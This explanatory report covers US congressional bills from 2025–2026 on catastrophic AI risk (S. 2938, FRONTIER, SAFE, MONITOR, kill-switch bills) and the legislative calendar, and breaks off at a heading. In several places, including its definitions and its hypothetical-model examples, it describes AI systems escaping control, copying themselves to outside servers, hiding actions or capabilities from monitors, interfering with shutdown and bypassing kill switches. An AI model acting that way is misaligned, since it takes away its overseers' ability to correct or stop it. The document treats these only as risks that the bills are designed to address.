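# Bills in the US Congress on catastrophic AI risk, and how the legislative calendar limits their passage

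## How Congress passes a law, and when a bill expires

In 2025 and 2026, members of the United States Congress wrote a series of bills on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, which is roughly the risk that an advanced AI system causes mass casualties or very large damage, or escapes its developer's control. Some of the bills would make companies test or license their most capable systems, known as frontier models. Others would require a way to shut such systems down, or would ban the most powerful ones outright. By 3 December 2026, the 119th Congress, which sits from January 2025 to January 2027, had enacted 155 laws, according to the National Archives' *Public Laws* list for 2026 and its companion for 2025, *119th Congress*. None has a title that mentions artificial intelligence; the closest is a May 2025 law on deepfakes. One explanation is that Congress ran short of time. Another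 is that its members disagreed and would still have disagreed if they had had another year. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how a bill moves through Congress and when it expires.

In 2026 Republicans held the House, the Senate and the White House, under President Donald Trump. They had 53 Senate seats to the Democrats' 45, with two independents, according to BillTrack50's *United States Stats*. They led the House 218 to 213 in early January, according to ASA, a trade association. Pressure to pass an AI safety bill rose sharply that September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 10 September) reported that his resignation was the main spur for a bill being negotiated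 by Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans. Members were also reacting to a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack began with a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about it and other cases of "AI models going rogue". OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, and on 9 September it emailed congressional offices to urge members to act. A week later, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but cautioned that action might not be quick.

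### From introduction to signature

A bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. House members submit the text electronically or drop it into the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor, while senators hand it to the clerks. The bill then gets a number, prefixed H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the steps that follow and says that many bills do not take them in the standard order.

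The Speaker of the House then refers a House bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it. The Senate nearly always refers a bill to a single committee, the one with jurisdiction over its predominant subject. In either chamber, the committee's chair then has most of the power, because a committee receives far more bills than it can study. The chair chooses which bills get a hearing, where witnesses testify, and which get a markup, where members amend the text and vote on it. A bill can advance without a hearing, but few advance without a markup, and chairs rarely hold one unless they expect a majority to vote yes. If a majority does vote yes, the committee reports the bill to its chamber, often with a written report that explains the provisions and estimates their cost. The committee may not file the bill until some time after the vote, so a bill that has been "ordered reported"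 may still be in committee.

A bill reported by a committee goes onto a calendar, a list of bills eligible for a floor vote. The calendar sets no dates, and many bills on it never get a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Most that do pass under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. For most others, the Rules Committee writes the terms of debate, and a simple majority is enough to pass the bill. A Senate majority can't force a vote this way, so a bill there needs either unanimous consent or, usually, 60 votes for cloture, which ends debate.

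Both chambers must then agree on identical text. The second chamber usually accepts what the first one passed. Otherwise, the two can trade amended versions until one accepts the other's text, or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise. Conferences are now rare. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) lists one conference report for 2023, and the Congressional Record's *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists none for 2024. H.R. 2347, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, is a recent example of trading versions. The Senate passed it with a substitute text on 19 November 2026, according to Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026), an online tracker. The House accepted the Senate's version on 1 December by 249 votes to 176, and the president signed it two days later.

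The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he does neither, it becomes law, except in some cases where Congress has adjourned in the meantime. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but this seldom happens. The president vetoed 13 measures during the 118th Congress (2023 to 2025), and Congress overrode none of them.

None of these steps has a minimum length. In 2023 a member introduced the bill to raise the debt ceiling on 29 May, the House passed it on 31 May, the Senate passed it on 1 June, and the president signed it on 3 June. The House had referred it to more than a dozen committees, none of which reported it. That same year the Senate passed S. 619, on declassifying intelligence about the origin of COVID-19, on the day it was introduced, and it became law 19 days later. The debt ceiling bill faced a hard financial deadline, and S. 619 had almost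 no opponents. A crowded calendar alone therefore cannot explain why a bill failed. It matters most for bills that must go through the longer procedure because somebody objects to them.

### Drafts, bills and riders

Much of a bill's writing happens before it is introduced. A discussion draft is a text that members or their staff circulate for comment. It has no number, neither chamber can vote on it, and its drafters can rewrite or drop it without notice. The Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune text was still unintroduced on 10 September 2026, when people close to the talks told the news site Semafor that introduction could come as early as the following week. Reporters often call such a text a "bill", which makes it sound further along than it is. A committee chair can, however, put a draft before the committee for markup in place of a referred bill, and in some cases the committee can report the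 result as a new bill.

A stand-alone bill moves under its own number and needs its own votes. A rider is a provision that members attach to a bill on another subject so that the two pass together. The best bill to attach one to is a must-pass bill, which Congress feels obliged to enact by a certain date, such as the annual defense authorization. A rider needs no separate floor vote, and opponents who fail to remove it have to accept it or vote against the whole bill. In the House, an amendment must normally be germane, meaning on the same subject as the text it would change, though the House can waive this rule. The Senate doesn't require this of most amendments. Representative Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, told TribLive in March 2026 that he gets his language into defense and water bills this way, even though it never appears in his own legislative statistics.

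A bill's number does not reliably identify its subject. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars for March 2, 2026* (2026) lists H.R. 6500 as the AGOA Extension Act, a bill on trade with Africa. Six months later, the president signed H.R. 6500 as the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, a temporary spending law.

### Sessions, Congresses and the January deadline

A Congress lasts two years and has two sessions of about a year each. The first session of the 119th Congress ran from 3 January 2025 to 3 January 2026, and the second began the same day. A pending bill keeps its number and its progress when the session changes, so some laws enacted in 2026 have 2025 in their titles. For example, the president signed the Holocaust Expropriated Art Recovery Act of 2025 in April 2026.

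Only the Congress in which a bill was introduced can pass it, so every AI bill from 2025 or 2026 expires on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have agreed on its text by then. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but it gets a new number and starts the process over. The widely used tracking site GovTrack calls the full two years a "session" in *Bills and Resolutions in Congress*, and many newspapers do the same. When they write that a bill dies at the end of the session, they generally mean the end of the Congress.

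Congress also passes most of its laws in the second year of each two-year Congress. GovTrack's rule of thumb, quoted by TribLive, is that two-thirds of them pass then. The share was higher and rising in the three most recent complete Congresses, based on the numbers in the National Archives' *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers*.

| Congress | Laws, first session | Laws, second session | Total | Second-session share |
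|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116th (2019–2021) | 108 | 236 | 344 | 69% |
| 117th (2021–2023) | 81 | 281 | 362 | 78% |
| 118th (2023–2025) | 34 | 240 | 274 | 88% |
| 119th (to 3 December 2026) | 72 | 83 | 155 | 54% so far |

The count for the 119th Congress is thus low partly because its term has not ended. The 118th had passed only 137 laws at the same point, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026), and it doubled that number in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

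### How often a bill becomes law

Most bills never become law. The Congressional Record's tallies show that in the 118th Congress, the last complete one, members introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions (which can also become law) in 2023 and 2024. Committees in the chamber where each measure started reported 1,404 of them, or 8.5 percent, and 274, or about 1.7 percent, became law.

The rate for the 119th Congress so far is about half that. USAFacts counted 17,500 bills and 149 laws by 2 December 2026, or 0.85 percent. The Archives' count is 155 because it includes six more laws that the president signed on 2 and 3 December. In mid-October, when the count was 121, *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (DeSilver, 2026) found that only the 118th had enacted fewer laws by that stage in the past four decades.

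In the 119th Congress, 87.3 percent of bills had no further action after referral to a committee. Another 2.4 percent got out of committee but stalled before a floor vote. By USAFacts' count, only 71 bills lost a floor vote in either chamber. Bills fail because nobody schedules them, and very rarely because a majority votes them down. It is hard to tell from outside why a bill wasn't scheduled, since a chair who never calls a markup may have had no free week or may have known that the bill lacked the votes.

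The raw rate also understates how much of what members write becomes law, mainly because Congress enacts many bills as parts of other bills. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman 2024) used text analysis to look for the language of Senate bills in laws with other names. Of the roughly 550 Senate bills per Congress that got past the committee stage, 7 percent became law inside another bill in the 115th Congress (2017–2019). By the 117th, the share was 18 percent, or 102 bills, and another 29 percent became law on their own. Counting only stand-alone laws in the 117th would therefore miss nearly two in five of the bills that were enacted. Among House bills that reached the Senate, the share enacted inside other laws rose from 7 to 12 percent. These findings do not extend to the thousands of bills that never left committee, and they depend on judgments about when two texts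 match.

Laws have also become longer. The Congress of 1947–1948 enacted 906 public laws averaging 2.5 pages, according to a table from the think tank Brookings (2024). The 119th Congress's 155 laws average more than 21 pages, and seven of them fill 2,806 of the 3,329 total pages. The defense authorization of December 2025 alone takes up 1,259 pages. The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)* used similar page totals to argue that Congress had a busy year. Length is a crude measure of importance, but a two- or three-page provision on AI testing would be easy to fit into a package as long as the defense authorization, and easy to overlook there.

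Double counting also lowers the rate, because members often introduce the same proposal in both chambers and at most one of the two bills can become law. The bills that pass are not a representative sample of those introduced. Of the 149 laws in USAFacts' count, 31 concern public lands and natural resources, and many of those are two-page transfers of a single parcel. An average over all bills is weak evidence about the chances of a bill to regulate the country's largest AI companies, which has little in common with a bill to transfer a ranger station to Gila County, Arizona.

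## Bills to test, audit or license advanced AI models

Between September 2025 and December 2026, members of Congress proposed several federal checks on the most advanced AI models. The proposals differ most in what a developer would have to do before releasing a model. The least strict would require it to publish a safety plan and a report. Others would require it to give testers access to the model, and the strictest would require it to wait for the government's approval. The proposals range in form from numbered bills to a Senate draft that nobody outside the talks had seen by mid-September 2026.

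### Testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would create an Energy Department program to test advanced systems and judge how likely they are to cause harm or escape human control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers would have to take part in the program and provide information about the systems on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

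The testing would include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and third-party evaluations. Developers would get the results, and the Energy Secretary would use them to design a permanent evaluation system, according to Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*. The U.S. Senate text of the bill requires the secretary's plan to summarize what testers found about a model's potential as a weapon, its ability to copy itself, any scheming, and its ability to automate AI development. The plan must then recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements that fit those findings.

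S. 2938 works in two stages. The first makes testing compulsory but sets no minimum score, so a company that cooperated could release a model that had tested badly. Licensing would come up only in the second stage, as a recommendation from the secretary. The sponsors reason that the government should learn what these systems can do before it writes detailed rules. The drawback is that a license requirement would have to wait for the tests, the plan and probably another act of Congress. By September 2026 federal agencies were already doing some of this testing informally. Hawley told Roll Call that he was glad of it and wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

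### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill began as a much longer discussion draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The draft would have codified the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and the job of writing voluntary standards, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Large developers would have had to write and carry out risk management plans before releasing new models. The draft would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that had already brought Trahan significant pushback,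 according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same six members introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* called seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. The bill shows some signs of haste, such as numbering its definitions but then referring to them by letter, which is the kind of error committees fix at markup.

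The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, each with all the duties of the one below. Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". When it releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. It must report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. If the incident threatens death or serious injury, the company must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

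The middle tier, "large" developers, covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. They must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they identify dangerous capabilities, decide whether to release a model or use it internally, and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Each year, they must pay an outside auditor to check that they have followed the framework. They must also register with the department and, normally every three months, send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

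A company with a weak framework could pass the annual audit, which covers only whether the company followed its own framework. Companies in the top tier, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would therefore also have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether their framework and conduct are good enough. These organizations are private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor must report at least every six months and must have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. After each report, the company has 14 days to describe how it will address any problems, and the assessor has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate.

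A model meets the bill's standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The department must write minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill has no formula for comparing benefits with risk, so much is left to the assessor's judgment. For example, a company that expects its model to speed up drug discovery could argue that large benefits justify a risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful product.

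An assessor's bad report would not by itself keep a model off the market or trigger the bill's penalties of up to $1 million a day. Those penalties apply to a large developer that ignores its own framework, or to a very large one that refuses to hire an assessor, denies it access or fails to respond to its report. The fines are modest for companies of this size. One violation that lasted a full year would cost at most $365 million, and a developer counts as very large only if it has spent $10 billion on AI in three years. Operating without registering would cost $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year.

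#### Emergency orders

The government could stop a model only through the bill's emergency power, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor that finds such a risk must refer the case to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without notifying the company first if the danger is too close to allow a warning. That order lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary bears the burden of showing that the evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

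A company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. It might therefore have to switch off its most valuable product for six weeks before a judge reviewed the evidence. Challenges to final orders would go to the federal district court in Washington. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison. An order would also cover new versions of the model, including any retrained under another name, and, unless the secretary exempted them, later models trained largely on its outputs.

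The same section would make these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction imposed another way. Companies would therefore gain a hearing, a time limit and a written explanation, and a future administration could no longer adapt other laws for this purpose.

#### The office, the dates and state law

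Nearly everything else in the bill depends on a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. It provides no budget beyond registration fees, which may cover only the cost of registration, and drops the June draft's money for CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the result would be an "unprepared, underpowered office". The post also noted that the official could raise the thresholds for coverage but never lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and escape the law. Congress could still fund the office through a spending bill, so the lack of money is easier to fix than the limit on changing the thresholds.

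The emergency power and the duty to publish reports on new models would apply as soon as the bill became law. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and assessors. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The largest developers would have a year from the date the department licensed its first available assessor. If the department used its full 180 days and licensed an assessor the next day, the largest developers' deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment.

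H.R. 9925 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as the laws at issue. The summary suggests that the sponsors meant to displace laws already in force as well, though the word "new" could be read to spare them. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people that use AI, and their protections for children, and could still set terms for their own purchases of AI.

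This clause is narrower than the one in the June draft. The change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft but endorsed the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The sponsors also dropped the draft's three-year limit on preemption. Roll Call still described a three-year preemption in September 2026, but the U.S. House of Representatives text has no end date. Under the June draft, a state whose AI audit law was preempted would have regained its authority after three years unless Congress extended the ban, while under H.R. 9925 it would regain that authority only if Congress changed the law.

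### The Senate draft and Cantwell's framework

The text that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating in September 2026 would put developers under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would leave them more freedom over how to meet that duty than FRONTIER, which specifies which documents a company must produce and which outsiders it must hire. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays terms that two Senate aides and others close to the talks gave to Reuters. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities and would override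 state AI laws.

Senators were considering a duty of care for AI developers. Under one version, the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would let a regulator act before anyone was harmed, whereas in most of American law a duty of care is enforced through lawsuits after someone has been hurt. How well it worked would depend on what counted as proof. A company's own test results are easy to supply but hard to check, so an independent evaluation would give the government more information, though it costs more.

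Stan reported on 14 September that the negotiators were still disputing who would run the safety tests and had not settled the extent of the government's power. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Aides told Roll Call that the text built on an AI innovation and accountability bill that she and Thune had moved through committee in the previous Congress. The draft was still unreleased on 15 September, so all of these terms came from people in or near the talks.

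Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was outside those talks. In September she called on the Senate floor for strong federal standards with independent testing, and she opposed replacing state laws with a weak federal law. In October she published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, which sets out what she wants in a law but is not a bill the Senate can pass. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat released draft legislation the same day to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The AI Safety Board bill would require access to a model 45 days before release, which would give examiners a fixed period with a finished model. Neither H.R. 9925 nor the Senate draft, as reported, would guarantee that.

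### Three texts from late 2026

By 4 December 2026 Trahan had revised FRONTIER, and two further texts had appeared that week. One was a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, from Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The other was the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced in a package of AI bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three texts in *The strongest AI bills yet*, for the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws.

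That last point is the biggest change from July. The original FRONTIER Act offered companies a single national rule in exchange for federal oversight, and the revised one does not. Obernolte, the former Republican co-lead, had not formally joined the new version as of 4 December, though Trahan said she was still talking with him. His bill, H.R. 9925, is a separate text, and a December headline about "the FRONTIER Act" may refer to either. The revised version is the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

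MONITOR would create a licensing system under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. Independent verification organizations would evaluate models, as in both versions of FRONTIER, but a model could not go on sale while the developer waited for a decision. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions" and argued that only legislation could require them of every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff 2026). A White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Part of what these bills would require may therefore exist before Congress votes on any of them, though a later president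 could withdraw an executive demand far more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, including the companies' own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators would avoid the conflict of interest that private assessors face because their clients pay them. But the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire people who understand frontier models well enough to test them.

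The sponsors had published an outline on 19 November. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy said it left room for Utah to write its own safeguards. Beyer said they were still consulting experts on the text and working with the committees that would handle it. The December draft also contains what Hashim and colleagues call an ambitious liability regime, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke into another company's servers during testing, its developer could not defend itself by showing that nobody had told the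 model to do so.

#### Limits on the growth of capabilities

SAFE is the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI development. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing a frontier model, such as computing power. A limit on computing power might cap how much larger one training run could be than the last. A limit on capabilities could, for instance, cap how much harder the tasks that a new model completes could be than those its predecessor managed.

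Computing power is easy to measure, but a limit on it would miss a large jump in capabilities that came from a more efficient training method. A limit on capabilities would catch that jump, but only after training had produced it and only if the tests were good. Evaluators would have to decide in advance which abilities mattered and how to score them. A company would also learn its model's score only after paying to train it.

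A related provision would let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". It is aimed mainly at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would decide whether to use either power. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will, and in September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. An administration with that view could leave SAFE's limits on growth unused even if they became law.

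#### The 18-month delay

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders under SAFE almost as soon as it became law, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed it on 3 January 2027, the day this Congress ends, most duties would begin in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. During the delay, the government could stop a model it already knew to be dangerous, but it would have no evaluators inside the companies to identify such models.

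The delay looks less unusual compared with the original FRONTIER Act, which would probably have given the largest companies at least as long to hire a licensed assessor. In both cases, most of the time is for setting up an institution to write the standards and hire or license the testers, which has to happen before companies can comply. A shorter delay would put the rules in force earlier, but developers might then have to wait for evaluators who did not yet exist. Under a licensing system, that wait would amount to a temporary ban on new models.

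### What counts as a catastrophe

FRONTIER has the most exact definition of catastrophic risk. The House text defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Stock market losses don't count as property damage. The incident must happen in one of three ways. The model could help somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon by providing assistance that isn't publicly available. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

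S. 2938 defines the risks it covers by the type of event instead of the number of victims. The Energy Department would look for adverse incidents such as loss of control, and the program would protect against risks to national security, public safety and civil liberties, according to Briefly. The Senate negotiators may have had a narrower scope in mind than either of these descriptions. Cruz wrote on social media that he, Klobuchar and Thune were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, according to Stan, though his post is not a formal definition.

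Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server without permission and runs there for a week without doing damage. Under S. 2938, testers should look for this behavior. Under FRONTIER, it is a catastrophic risk only if the escape could foreseeably have led to more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The developer would still have to report it as a "critical safety incident", a wider category that includes loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began with a test at OpenAI, would probably also qualify. But FRONTIER does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that a model remained under control even if it misbehaved for an hour before engineers stopped it.

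A dollar threshold gives companies and judges a definite standard to argue over, and it keeps the regulator away from minor failures. But because it applies to each incident separately, it leaves out harm that accumulates. A model that helped with a hundred separate frauds of $20 million each would contribute to $2 billion in losses without any single fraud reaching the threshold. A list of worrying behaviors covers more but makes it harder for a company to know what would put it in breach. That uncertainty matters less under S. 2938, where an adverse finding leads to a report, but companies would have good reason to want a dollar threshold in a bill that could take a product off the market.

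### One model under three bills

Imagine a company that has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI in the past three years. It has just trained a model using 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It wants its engineers to start using the model in March and customers to have it in June. This example assumes that each bill is fully in force.

Under S. 2938, the company would have to enter the Energy Department's program before June. It would supply the information the department asked for, and government and outside testers would try to make the model misbehave. If they found that the model sometimes hid its actions from its operators, they would tell the company, and the secretary would use the finding to help shape the plan for permanent rules. The company could still release the model in June, because it had cooperated.

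Under MONITOR, the company would need a license for the model. An independent verification organization would evaluate the model, and the new regulator in the Commerce Department would decide whether to approve it. The same finding could delay or prevent the June release, so the company would have a strong reason to fix the problem first. It would also have to plan around the regulator's timetable. Hashim and colleagues describe approval for release, so whether the engineers could use the model in March would depend on the bill's other provisions.

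Under SAFE, the checks would begin earlier. Government evaluators already working at the company would test the model before the engineers could use it in March, and it would have to meet federal safety standards. It would have to meet them again before June, when the secretary could block the release. If the engineers planned to use the model to design its own successor, CAISI could require them to keep a specified degree of human oversight. CAISI could also have required the company to set a limit on growth. Training with 5 × 10²⁶ operations might have exceeded that limit, in which case the company should have stopped before finishing.

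H.R. 9925 would require much less at release. Those revenues and that spending would put the company in the top tier, so it would already have a framework, an auditor and an assessor. But in June it would only have to publish its report on the model by the time customers got access. Nobody could make the company delay the release unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

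The table sets out the main terms of the six texts, leaving out Cantwell's framework and the AI Safety Board bill.

| Proposal | Form | Who checks | Needed before release | Power to stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Bill, September 2025 | Energy Department, with third parties | Participation in testing | Ban on deployment by developers that do not take part | No preemption |
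| FRONTIER, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte, Trahan) | Bill, July 2026 | Private auditors; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Published report; safety framework for large developers | Emergency orders of 45 and then 90 days | Preempted in three areas, with no end date |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz text | Unreleased draft, September 2026 | In dispute | Reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks | Government could block release, subject to court challenge | Overridden |
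| Revised FRONTIER (Trahan) | Revised text, late 2026 | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standard | Government could block dangerous models | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies | Tests before internal use and release; federal safety standards | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Stronger laws survive |
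| MONITOR (Schiff) | Bill, late 2026 | Independent verification organizations | Government approval | Refusal of approval | Stronger laws survive |

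## Bills to require a shutdown switch or ban superintelligence

The testing and licensing bills are meant to catch dangerous models before they reach customers. Two other bills from 2026 would require that someone be able to shut down a dangerous model that is released anyway. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further and would outlaw the most capable systems, regardless of their test results.

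### Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act

On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. He said the bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and that the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His main worry was recursive self-improvement, which he thought could put a model beyond effective human control. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to such an open-ended mandate, which blocked the bill.

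A shutdown switch is easy to build for a model that customers use over the internet. The model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, so stopping those servers stops the model for everyone. It is harder to be sure that the developer would do this in time. A shutdown would cost it revenue and cut off its customers, so a developer that wasn't sure how serious a problem was would have a strong reason to wait.

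The main objection to the bill is that a switch can't reach copies running on other people's computers. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Whoever runs a downloaded copy controls the software around it and can remove the developer's shutdown command. The same is true of stolen weights and of weights that a model has copied to an outside server. The German broadcaster DW raised two more problems with kill switches in general: they would not stop a model still in testing, and models might one day learn to bypass them.

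A shutdown switch works on hosted models, and stopping a model early gives it less time to copy itself. These are good reasons to have a switch, but it doesn't help with weights that are already public. Kennedy also describes the duty as tied to selling a model, so it is unclear whether a developer that gave its model away would need a switch.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The department would act through the director of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security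 Agency.

The bill applies to AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It places duties on companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The department would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. It could therefore lower the thresholds as well as raise them, which FRONTIER's under secretary could not do.

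Within the same 90 days, the department would have to write a rule requiring each company to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account and shut the system down. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under FRONTIER. The department's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down would be due on day 180, three months after the mandatory rule.

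#### What would trigger an order

The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by a model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Both thresholds are well below FRONTIER's. A model could also trigger an order without causing any damage, by interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

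The Homeland Security Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The company would carry out the order, warn its users and preserve the model's weights, so it could restart the model later. The department would then verify the shutdown through an audit, an inspection or the model's data, and report to Congress. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice FRONTIER's maximum, but the bill has no prison terms. Most other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

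#### Whether a government could abuse the power

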